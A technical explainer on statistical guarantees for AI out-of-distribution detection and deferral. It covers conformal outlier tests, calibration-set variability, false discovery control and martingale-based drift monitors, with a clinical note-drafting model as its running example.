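# Statistical guarantees that an AI system notices it is out of distribution

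## What it means to say that an AI notices unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning system learned from. More exactly, an input is out of distribution when it comes from a different probability distribution than the data developers used to build and calibrate the system. Developers have often assumed that training, testing and operation all draw on the same distribution, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call the "closed-world assumption" in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. This assumption does not hold on roads or in hospitals, so developers add a detector and a rule for what happens when it fires. Usually the system defers, meaning that it withholds its answer or action and stops, asks, or hands over to a person.

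Developers want to cite this behaviour in an assurance case (or safety case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice back six decades, chiefly in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors, and AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has set out to sketch such arguments for advanced AI models. A mathematical proof about the detector is attractive evidence for such a case, but "the AI notices unfamiliar inputs and defers" combines several claims, and proving one does not prove the others.

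### A note-drafting model changes departments

An ambient AI scribe processes the audio of a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. Suppose a hospital has tested one in primary care and now wants to use it in spine surgery. Two things can change.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. The surgeons' patients mention different drugs and symptoms, and more of them may bring an interpreter, but any given conversation still calls for the same note as before. If x is the conversation and y is the right note, then p(x), the distribution of conversations, changes, while p(y|x), the distribution of right notes for a given conversation, does not.

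Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different right answer. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at one Californian health system for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, and the interviews contain many examples of how the right note depends on the specialty. Rheumatologists wanted the note to grade disease activity as low, moderate or high. A neurosurgeon needed it to state how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had already tried, because insurers ask for that before they approve an operation. One subspecialist complained that the drafts "sounded like an internal medicine doctor". The same recorded conversation about back pain can therefore have one right note in primary care and another in spine surgery. If only the right note changes and the conversations stay the same, a detector that takes only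 the conversations as input cannot detect the shift.

There is little evidence on how much harm such a move does. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026), 16 specialists rated AI notes from staged consultations on a 50-point scale. Average scores ranged from 32 in cardiology to more than 41 in neurology, but with so few clinicians the difference could be due to chance (P = .09). The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison over 710 emergency visits in which AI notes matched those of human scribes for adults but were worse for children. Children may be less familiar to the AI, but the comparison cannot show that this caused the difference.

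Authors use these terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes at test time, which Hodge and colleagues classify as label shift. The definition of concept shift also has a problem, which Chen and Xia (2026) work out formally in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Measuring concept shift means comparing the old and new right answers for the same input. If the new department brings inputs that never occurred in the old one (children, say, where the old clinic saw only adults), there is no old answer to compare, and the usual measure can take any value. Chen and Xia instead match the new inputs to nearby old ones, minimising the total distance between matched inputs, and compare the right answers within each pair. The simple definition works well enough where old and new inputs overlap.

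### Four claims in one sentence

A developer who says that the note-drafting model "notices and defers" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Error it limits | Rule that meets it trivially |
|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms: it rarely flags familiar inputs | Needless interruptions | Never flag |
| Few misses: it flags unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs that pass unflagged | Always flag |
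| A prompt alarm: it flags a change within a stated number of steps | Long operation under changed conditions | Always flag |
| Correct when not deferring: whatever it does without handing over is right | Wrong answers and harmful actions | Always defer |

The trivial rules show how little each claim implies about the others. A detector that never fires raises no false alarms but misses everything. One that always fires misses nothing and is never late, but it makes the model useless. A third detector ignores the input and flags one note in twenty at random. Its false-alarm rate (the probability of flagging a familiar input or, for a system that carries out whole tasks, a run that would have gone well) is provably exactly 5% for every distribution. Its detection rate (the probability of flagging an unfamiliar input, or a run that will fail) is also 5%. A proof that a detector's false-alarm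 rate is at most 5% therefore doesn't show that it detects unfamiliar inputs any better than random flagging.

Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, not just ask for "a robust OOD detector". The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose the scribe handles 1,000 familiar consultations and 50 unfamiliar ones, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%. The clinicians get 50 false alarms and 45 true ones, and 5 unfamiliar consultations go undetected. More than half of the alarms are false, and that share would be higher if unfamiliar consultations were rarer.

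The claim that a system is correct when it does not defer is about mistakes rather than unfamiliarity. A model can be wrong about familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector that has failed to learn a particular sign because its developers tuned it for the best overall score. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch that error. Conversely, many unfamiliar inputs are easy, and failing to flag those does no harm.

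Noticing an unfamiliar input also does not guarantee that a model will defer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested frontier language models on questions that lacked information needed for an answer. The models did well on solvable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of the deficient ones, and a model could recognise that something was missing and still give a definite answer. Ordinary software can prevent this by blocking the output whenever a detector fires, but if the model itself has to act on what it has recognised, the developer needs separate evidence that it does.

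### Errors over time

False-alarm and detection rates describe single inputs. A monitor that watches a stream of notes for a change needs measures that involve time, and Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, define the two usual ones. Let τ be the time of the alarm and τ* the time of the change. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed:

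ARL = E[τ], with no change.

The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm, and its expected value is

EDD = E[τ − τ* | τ > τ*],

where the condition leaves out alarms that came too early. Zhou and colleagues liken the two quantities to the two classical errors of a statistical test, rejecting a true hypothesis and failing to reject a false one. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both.

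A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one input can be too high for a stream. If a detector flags 5% of familiar notes, and the flags fall independently, its average run length (the mean number of notes up to the first false alarm) is 20. A clinic that writes 100 notes a day would see about five false alarms daily. An average run length of 1,000 notes would reduce this to about one false alarm every ten working days on average. But if the chance of a false alarm is the same at every note, nearly one such monitor in ten will raise one on its first day. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that a guarantee on average run length concerns only the first false alarm and does not bound the number of alarms after restarts.

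Some authors set a deadline for detection instead of using the average delay. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which monitors long dialogues with language models, counts an alarm before the change as false and an alarm within 33 turns after it as a detection. A deadline is often more useful for an assurance case, because the mean delay can be 20 notes even if an occasional change goes undetected for several hundred, and that long delay may be the one that hurts somebody.

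### Shuffled records and the calibration set

Developers seldom know the distribution of their own data, so they set the detector's threshold using a calibration set, which is held-out data from familiar conditions. In the running example, this might be 500 primary-care consultations that were not used in training. The developer computes a nonconformity score for each consultation, which measures how strange it looks, and sets the threshold so that few of the 500 scores exceed it. The data must be held out because the model has already adapted to its training examples, which therefore get lower scores than new examples would. A threshold based on them would be too low, and the detector would often flag familiar patients.

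Proving something about future notes from the calibration set requires an assumption. The usual one is exchangeability, which means that the data are equally likely to come in any order. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain it with a bag of numbered tiles. Five tiles marked 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7 have 30 distinct orderings, and the sequence that produced them is exchangeable if each ordering has probability 1/30 given the contents of the bag. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the order as "simply a random shuffle" of the values.

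Independent draws from one distribution are the standard example of exchangeable data, but exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Shafer and Vovk give an example that amounts to having two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. If you pick a coin at random and toss it twice, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability 0.09, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a first head raises the chance of a second from 50% to 82%.

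Exchangeability fails if a hospital moves a model from primary care to spine surgery after the fifth of ten records, because the five primary-care records always come first. If the records were shuffled, they would come first in only one of the 252 possible arrangements of the two record types. Exchangeability can also fail without a move, since one patient's follow-up visits may be close together in the stream and resemble each other, making neighbouring records more alike than distant ones.

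If the calibration records and a new record are exchangeable, the new record's score is equally likely to have any rank among all the scores. The guarantee for the conformal p-value, which is that rank written as a fraction, follows from this. So does the guarantee for test martingales built on such ranks, which track the wealth of a bettor who cannot expect to gain while the data stay exchangeable.

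But the symmetry holds only while nothing has changed, so it can support a bound on false alarms or on the average run length but cannot by itself support one on misses or delay after a real shift. Claims about detection need either an assumption about how the new data differ or an experiment with particular shifts.

### Self-report and outside detectors

The number that a detector compares with its threshold can come from the model itself. A developer can ask a language model how sure it is, or let it decline to answer. There is decent evidence that these responses reflect an internal confidence signal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted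 abstention in the second far better than rival explanations did. Directly altering Gemma 3's internal activations to boost the confidence signal made the model abstain less often, and suppressing the signal made it abstain more often.

However, stated confidence is difficult to use. Kumaran and colleagues found that it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' output probabilities did. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, got better results from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. AUROC is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one (0.5 is chance). But the study had only 99 questions, with eight or nine errors per model. Rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning, while holding the answers fixed,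 moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt's tone can also inflate stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities. So a threshold that a developer calibrated under one wording may not work under another.

The alternative is an outside detector, a separate procedure that watches the model's inputs, outputs or internal activations. Hodge and colleagues call it a "wrapper" when a second algorithm surrounds the model, and a "filter" when the detector is part of the model and uses its features. A filter takes less computation to run, but its performance depends on the model's. An outside detector can still perform worse under distribution shift. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) examined a probe,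 a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. For the model Qwen3-Coder, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the programming language changed.

In Shafer and Vovk's treatment, any real-valued function may serve as the nonconformity score, and the guarantee still holds under exchangeability. A detector that only counted the vowels in each consultation transcript could provably keep its false-alarm rate under 5%, as could one that read the model's activations, but it would be very poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A model's stated confidence can also serve as the score. Whichever score is used, the guarantee bounds how often it crosses a threshold and does not establish whether the model is in any sense aware that its situation has changed.

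## Testing one input against calibration data

A conformal outlier test flags a new input if its nonconformity score ranks near the top of the calibration scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, worked out what such a test guarantees and where the guarantee is weaker than it looks. Let n be the number of calibration examples and s the score of the new input, with high scores for strange inputs. The conformal p-value is

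p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1),

and the detector flags the input when p is at most a chosen level α.

Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration consultations from primary care, and three of them score at least as high as a new consultation. Then p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04, and a detector with α = 0.05 flags the new one. A familiar consultation would get a p-value of 0.04 or less at most 4% of the time, which is different from the new consultation having a 4% chance of being familiar.

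### The proof from ranks

Suppose the new input is familiar, so that its score and the n calibration scores are exchangeable, and suppose for now that no two scores are equal. Line up all n + 1 scores from highest to lowest. Every order is equally likely, so the new score has probability 1/(n + 1) of being in first place, the same probability of being in second place, and so on down the line. If it is in place k, then k − 1 calibration scores are higher and p = k/(n + 1). The detector therefore flags the input exactly when k is at most α(n + 1). The number of such places is α(n + 1) rounded down, which gives

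P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The formula counts calibration scores that tie with the new score as higher than it. This can only raise p, so the bound still holds. The 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself. Without it, a familiar input that scored higher than every calibration input would get p = 0, and the detector would flag it however small α was.

The proof doesn't depend on what the score measures, so the bound holds even for a useless score such as the vowel count mentioned earlier. The developer only has to fix the score before using the calibration data. Because the proof assumes that the new input is familiar, it gives no bound on misses.

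### How unlucky a calibration set can be

The probability in the proof is averaged over both new inputs and calibration sets, so statisticians call the guarantee marginal. A hospital, however, has one calibration set and may use it for months. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the detector flags any input scoring above the fifth-highest calibration score. If the 99 consultations happened to include fewer unusual cases than is typical, that threshold is too low, and the false-alarm rate stays above 5% until the hospital recalibrates.

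If the scores are independent and continuous, we can calculate the exact probability that the detector's true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% by any given amount. For each calibration score, the share of all familiar consultations that score higher is a random number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The 99 calibration scores give 99 independent shares, and the true false-alarm rate is the fifth-smallest of them. It follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The chance that the true rate exceeds 8% is about 9.5%. This happens when four or fewer of the 99 calibration consultations come from the highest-scoring 8% of familiar ones, compared with an expected number of about eight.

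In general the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. For α = 0.05 this gives:

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that it exceeds 6% | Chance that it exceeds 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | 28% | 9.5% |
| 999 | 0.69 points | 7.9% | 0.008% |
| 9,999 | 0.22 points | under 0.001% | negligible |

With about a thousand examples, a rate of 8% is very unlikely, but 6% is still quite possible. Smaller values of α require more data, because the spread relative to α shrinks only as 1/√(nα). Bates and colleagues point out that with α = 0.01, the true rate can easily exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 examples.

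Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the Beta formula on about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They split the photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, set α to 0.1, and, for each set, measured the calibrated detector's false-alarm rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates scattered around 10%, and the best-fitting Beta distribution was very close to the predicted one.

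The calculation requires independent examples, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. If a hospital's 999 consultations come from only twenty clinicians, each with their own habits, they provide less information than 999 independent ones, and the true rate can vary more than the table shows.

Very low false-alarm rates require many calibration examples. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which the new input gets when it ranks as stranger than every calibration example. A detector with α = 1/10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration examples, and with fewer it never flags anything. With exactly 9,999, the threshold depends on the single strangest example, so the true false-alarm rate has about a 13.5% chance of being more than double the target.

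### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

A developer who wants a statement about one particular detector can use a stricter cutoff on p. Following the method in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025), the developer first sets a maximum false-alarm rate, say 5%, and a tolerated chance δ, say 10%, that an unlucky calibration set will produce a detector that exceeds it. The developer then uses the largest cutoff at which the Beta distribution of the detector's false-alarm rate puts no more than 10% of its probability above 5%.

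With 99 calibration examples, the detector may then flag only inputs with p ≤ 0.02, and with 999 examples, those with p ≤ 0.041. The hospital can state with 90% confidence that its own detector flags at most 5% of familiar consultations. At n = 99, the average false-alarm rate falls to 2%, but an unfamiliar consultation has to look much stranger before the detector flags it. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the same 90% confidence requires about 23,000 calibration examples instead of 9,999.

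This recipe covers one cutoff, which the developer must choose in advance. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that are valid at every cutoff at once, again with probability at least 1 − δ:

P[ P(p ≤ t | calibration set) ≤ t for all t ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A calibration-conditional p-value replaces an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ, a ceiling for the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. The ceilings b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ are chosen so that all n numbers stay below their ceilings with probability 1 − δ.

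Many sets of ceilings are valid, and the choice matters most for the smallest p-values, because the detector flags inputs with small p-values. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, the ceilings that Bates and colleagues derive from the generalised Simes inequality raise a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. A standard bound that adds the same amount to every p-value would raise the smallest to about 0.04, so the detector could hardly flag anything at strict levels. Because the ceilings cover all cutoffs, the developer can choose the cutoff after looking at the scores.

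### Flagging many inputs at once

A hospital that screens a month of consultations at once may care less about the false-alarm rate than about what share of its alarms are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged inputs that are familiar (counted as zero if the detector flags none). In the earlier example of 1,000 familiar and 50 unfamiliar consultations, a false-alarm rate of 5% meant that more than half of the alarms were false.

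The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of the m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. If all m inputs were familiar, about mp of them would be expected to have p-values at or below a threshold p. Setting p to the k-th p-value therefore gives an estimate of the number of false alarms. The procedure flags as many inputs as it can while this estimate is at most kα, a fraction α of the number flagged.

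Conformal p-values for different inputs are correlated because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new input looks stranger than it should, and all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two familiar inputs is 1/(n + 2), where n is the size of the calibration set. This correlation is tiny, but it can invalidate a test that adds up evidence from many inputs.

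One example is Fisher's combination test, which sums the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outlier. Because the p-values share the same calibration data, their small errors all go in the same direction instead of largely cancelling, as they would if the p-values were independent. In large samples, if the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the false alarm rate is at least 71.7%. Adjusting the test for the shared data can correct this.

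The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs no such repair. The p-values have a strong form of positive dependence, since a large p-value for one familiar input suggests that the calibration scores ran high, which makes large p-values more likely for the other inputs too. Benjamini and Yekutieli had already proved that the procedure controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence. Loosely, positive dependence concentrates false alarms in a few batches, so more batches have none, and the false proportion in any one batch cannot exceed 1. The proof requires the familiar inputs to be independent of each other and of the calibration data, but the outliers may depend on one another.

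The lower limit on p-values matters more here than for single inputs. Suppose the hospital screens those 1,050 consultations with 999 calibration examples and a target of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure accepts it only if k × 0.1/1,050 is at least 0.001, so k must be at least 11. A consultation would therefore go unflagged, however strange its score, unless at least ten others also had very small p-values.

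Bates and colleagues tested the method on seven standard datasets, using an isolation forest, a general-purpose outlier detector, for all of them. One input in ten was an outlier, and the target false discovery rate was 20%. They used a refinement of Benjamini–Hochberg that estimates how many inputs are familiar. The average false discovery rate was at or below the target on every dataset except one, where it was 20.2%. The method found 98% of the outliers in space-shuttle sensor data, 68% in credit-card fraud data, 1.2% in a forest-cover dataset and none in ALOI, a collection of object images. The guarantee was as valid on ALOI as on the shuttle data, even though the detector was useless there.

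The false discovery guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the false discovery rate averaged about 20%, but it was 26.6% or more for the worst tenth of calibration sets. Switching to calibration-conditional p-values fixed this but cut the share of outliers found from 42% to 10%. On the shuttle data, where the outliers were easy to separate, the switch barely reduced that share.

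Two later papers extend these results. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual proportion of false alarms in a batch, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg controls only its expected value. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) deals with inputs that are unusual only in context. For example, a drug dose that is normal for an adult might be alarming for a child, and a comparison with the whole calibration set could miss the child's case.

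### Benchmark results and the choice of score

Researchers usually compare out-of-distribution detectors by AUROC, which here measures how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. This number also depends on a finite sample of familiar data. Novello and colleagues therefore replaced the measured false-alarm rates in the AUROC calculation with calibration-conditional upper bounds that hold with 99% confidence, and recomputed the results of OpenOOD, a standard image benchmark.

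Most AUROCs fell by one to two percentage points. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples fell from 90.7 to 89.7 on the harder of two tests with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A good detector is still good after a drop of this size, but the drop is large compared with the differences that decide rankings. On the easier CIFAR-10 test, the top two methods scored 93.14 and 93.10. On ADBench, a benchmark for anomaly detection, the corrections were larger and more variable because many of its datasets are small.

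The correction accounts only for chance variation in the familiar data. Novello and colleagues took the detection rates directly from the benchmark's unfamiliar images, so a corrected AUROC does not guarantee similar performance on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

Detection depends far more on the score than on such corrections. Reehorst and Schniter compared several scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10, all at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For pictures from ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, the detection rates were:

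| Score | ImageNet pictures detected |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (distance from the average training example, adjusted for the spread of the data) | 4.3% |
| The classifier's highest class probability | 38.7% |
| CSI, a method that trains the network to recognise altered versions of the same picture | 90.1% |
| A combination of 24 scores | 95.7% |

The first of these is slightly worse than flagging pictures at random. The thresholds were set on the test data, so the experiment compares scores and does not test the false-alarm guarantee. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble those of CIFAR-10 more closely, the combination detected 54.3%, while a method that used fewer scores detected 59.8%.

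If a detector runs 24 tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and flags an input when any test does, its overall false-alarm rate can be far above 5%. Reehorst and Schniter first convert each score to a common scale, on which familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution and strange ones fall below zero. Their combined statistic gives a score well below zero a weight that grows with its square, and gives a score above zero very little weight. Several very ordinary scores therefore cannot cancel out one strange score, as they could in a plain sum.

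The formula treats the 24 scores as independent, which they are not. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because the last step treats the combined statistic as a single new score and computes its conformal p-value from fresh calibration data. But if the independence assumption is badly wrong, the detector will miss more out-of-distribution inputs.

### Tests on language models

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a conformal gate for a language model that provides one service, such as answering bank customers. The gate uses the model's internal activations to reject requests outside the service before the model answers. They tested it on older open-weight models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and compared several scores computed from the same activations.

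The false-alarm rate matched the theory's prediction, with the gate rejecting 5% to 6% of new inputs from the familiar distribution whichever score it used. Detection depended heavily on how different the unfamiliar inputs were. Most scores detected 98% to 100% of them when the familiar data were film-review sentences and the unfamiliar data were translation data. Detection was between 4% and 18% when both sets were banking requests, with 38 types familiar and 39 other types unfamiliar. The unfamiliar inputs a deployed service meets are probably closer to those in the banking test.

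A good AUROC did not guarantee any detection. In one test, newsgroup posts were the familiar inputs and sentence pairs from a reasoning dataset were the unfamiliar ones. Three scores had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84 but detected 0% of the unfamiliar inputs at the calibrated threshold. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds. The unfamiliar inputs scored higher than most familiar ones, but not higher than the few highest-scoring familiar ones, which set the threshold. A fourth score had a lower AUROC, 0.75, but detected 40%. Developers of a detector with a strict false-alarm limit should therefore report its detection rate at that limit.

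Li and colleagues also had a model paraphrase familiar banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. One score flagged all of the paraphrases and another flagged 13%. The first correctly detected that the wording came from a different distribution, but a service that rejected every reworded request would be of little use.

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, tested two medical language models, one for eye diseases and one for mental health, with questions from other areas of medicine. Their score assumes that a model's answers are more robust in its own specialty. They switched off a layer's most active neurons, five at a time up to thirty, until another language model judged that the answer had changed. They treated a question as more out of distribution if this took fewer neurons. They computed a p-value for each of three layers and combined them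 by doubling their average, which gives a valid p-value however the three depend on each other.

The AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.91 for the eye model and 0.95 and 0.96 for the mental-health model. The false-alarm bound held for the eye model at every threshold Gupta and colleagues tried, but the mental-health model's false-alarm rate exceeded it at high thresholds. They attribute this to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough. Another possible cause is that they left a layer out of the average when an answer never changed in it, although the merging rule assumes a fixed set of p-values.

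For one layer of the eye model, detection AUROC rose from 0.53 with the raw score to 0.77 with the conformal p-value. But a p-value computed from a single score ranks inputs in the same order as the score, so the conformal step should have left AUROC nearly unchanged. Most of the gain must come from some other difference between the two versions, perhaps how they treat answers that never changed.

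A developer can use the same test for other purposes by changing the calibration set. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) calibrates on prompts that did not lead to hallucinations and combines the p-values of several scores. With a large enough calibration set, the detector's false-alarm rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ. Here, a false alarm means that the detector flagged a sound answer, whether or not the prompt was familiar.

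### Coarse scores and changed sources

Language models tend to give round numbers. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Over nearly 40,000 emails, Claude used only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o only 10. The calibration set held 2,000 legitimate emails, so the guarantee limits how often the filter flags legitimate mail, with a target rate of 1%. In the study, unwanted mail meant phishing or spam, and about 71% of it was spam.

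| Model | Method | Legitimate emails flagged | Unwanted emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary threshold | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary threshold | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Both ordinary thresholds, tuned on separate validation data, missed the 1% target, and both conformal ones met it. But with GPT-4o, meeting the target meant letting through nearly half of the unwanted mail, because its scores took only ten values and a threshold can only go between two of them. One threshold flagged slightly too much legitimate mail, and the next stricter one flagged almost none.

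The filter caught more unwanted emails when its scores were finer. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomised answers from GPT-4o, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, and the filter caught 73.2% of unwanted emails while flagging 0.5% of legitimate ones. Breaking ties at random raised the share caught to 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, which makes it awkward to explain why the filter blocked one email and let an identical one through.

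The bound can fail when legitimate emails come from a new source. Bista and colleagues calibrated a smaller language model, BERT, on legitimate emails from the company Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another public collection. It flagged 2.1% of them, about twice the target. With Claude's scores, the rate stayed below the target after the same change of source, at 0.6%.

If the old and new familiar data differ by a total variation distance of ε, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than ε between them, the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε. This bound is often too weak to help with text. In the study, a simple classifier could tell which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so ε for the emails themselves is probably large, even though the false-alarm rate rose by only about one point. If only the inputs have changed, developers can restore the original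 bound of α by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new data, provided they know how the two distributions differ.

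## Monitoring a stream of labelled predictions: the WATCH system

Testing inputs one at a time fails to combine the evidence that builds up after a lasting change. Each input may look only slightly odd and stay below the threshold, even though a hundred such inputs in a row would leave little doubt. A test martingale combines this evidence. It is the wealth of a bettor who cannot expect to gain while the null hypothesis (here, that nothing has changed) holds. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses test martingales to monitor models whose predictions are later labelled with the right answer.

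In the running example, the label is the final note the clinician signed, and the nonconformity score could be the number of words the clinician changed. This score would measure how wrong the model was, whereas the scores in the previous section mostly measured how unusual the input looked.

### Betting on p-values

The bettor needs independent p-values. P-values that share one fixed calibration set are slightly correlated, so the classical construction ranks each new score among all the scores so far and breaks ties at random (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021, *Retrain or not retrain*). The stream begins with the calibration data so that the monitor can detect a change that came before the first deployed prediction.

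If the whole sequence is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose we know the first n scores but not their order. The last score is equally likely to have any rank, so its p-value is uniform. If we then learn that score and remove it, the other n − 1 are still in random order, so the p-value before it is also uniform, whatever the last one was. The same argument applies to each earlier p-value.

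The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and places a bet before seeing each p-value. WATCH uses the betting function

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε = −1, 0 or 1,

and each p-value multiplies the bettor's wealth by h(p). With ε = −1 the bettor gains when p is below 0.5, which happens when the model's error is larger than usual. With ε = 1 the bettor gains from unusually small errors, and ε = 0 means no bet. After n observations the wealth is

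Sₙ = h₁(p₁) × h₂(p₂) × … × hₙ(pₙ).

For example, a bettor who keeps ε = −1 and sees p-values of 0.04, 0.30 and 0.70 multiplies the wealth by 1.46, 1.20 and 0.80, and ends up with 1.40 times the starting wealth. If nothing has changed, the p-values are uniform and average 0.5, so h(p) averages 1 for every ε. The bettor then has no expected gain, even when choosing ε based on past p-values.

No one knows in advance which bet will win, so the Simple Jumper, a strategy that Vovk and colleagues use, splits the starting wealth equally among three accounts, one for each value of ε. The accounts grow or shrink separately, but before each bet the strategy takes 1% from each and divides the total equally among them, so that no account stays empty for long. WATCH averages five versions of this strategy, which redistribute between 0.01% and 100% of the wealth before each bet.

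### Ville's inequality

Wealth that cannot be expected to grow is unlikely ever to become large. Ville's inequality makes this exact: if nothing has changed,

P(Sₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

The proof uses a bettor who quits when their wealth reaches c. A rule for quitting cannot create an expected gain, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. If the bettor reaches c with probability q, the expected final wealth is at least qc, so q is at most 1/c. A hospital that sets the alarm at c = 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever having a false alarm, however many notes it monitors.

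The drawback is a minimum delay before an alarm. No bet multiplies the wealth by more than 1.5, and 1.5¹¹ is about 86 while 1.5¹² is about 130, so an alarm at 100 needs at least 12 observations, however large the change. The Simple Jumper starts with only a third of its wealth on the winning bet, so it needs 15 even if every p-value is zero. If a milder change leaves the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, wealth on the winning bet typically grows by about 19% per observation and takes about 27 observations to reach 100. This kind of monitor can therefore limit how long a fault lasts, but it cannot prevent the first dozen bad notes.

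This betting function misses some changes because it only detects shifts in the average p-value, as Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) points out in *Betting on Moments*. If some of the model's errors become much larger and others much smaller, the p-values pile up near 0 and 1 and may still average 0.5, in which case the bettor gains nothing. Betting functions that are higher-degree polynomials can detect such patterns.

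### Changes that come late

The bettor slowly loses money while waiting for a change. When Vovk and colleagues simulated a million observations without a change, the Simple Jumper's median wealth fell to about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, although its expected wealth was still 1 because of extremely rare lucky runs. After a late change, the bettor has to win back these losses before the alarm can sound.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids the problem by starting a new bettor, with a fresh unit of wealth, at every observation. It raises an alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches c:

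Rₙ = Sₙ/S₀ + Sₙ/S₁ + … + Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁ ≥ c.

The bettor who starts just before the change has not yet lost anything. If nothing has changed, each observation brings in one unit of wealth and the bets gain nothing on average, so the expected combined wealth equals the number of observations so far. The combined wealth is at least c when the alarm sounds, so the average run length is at least c.

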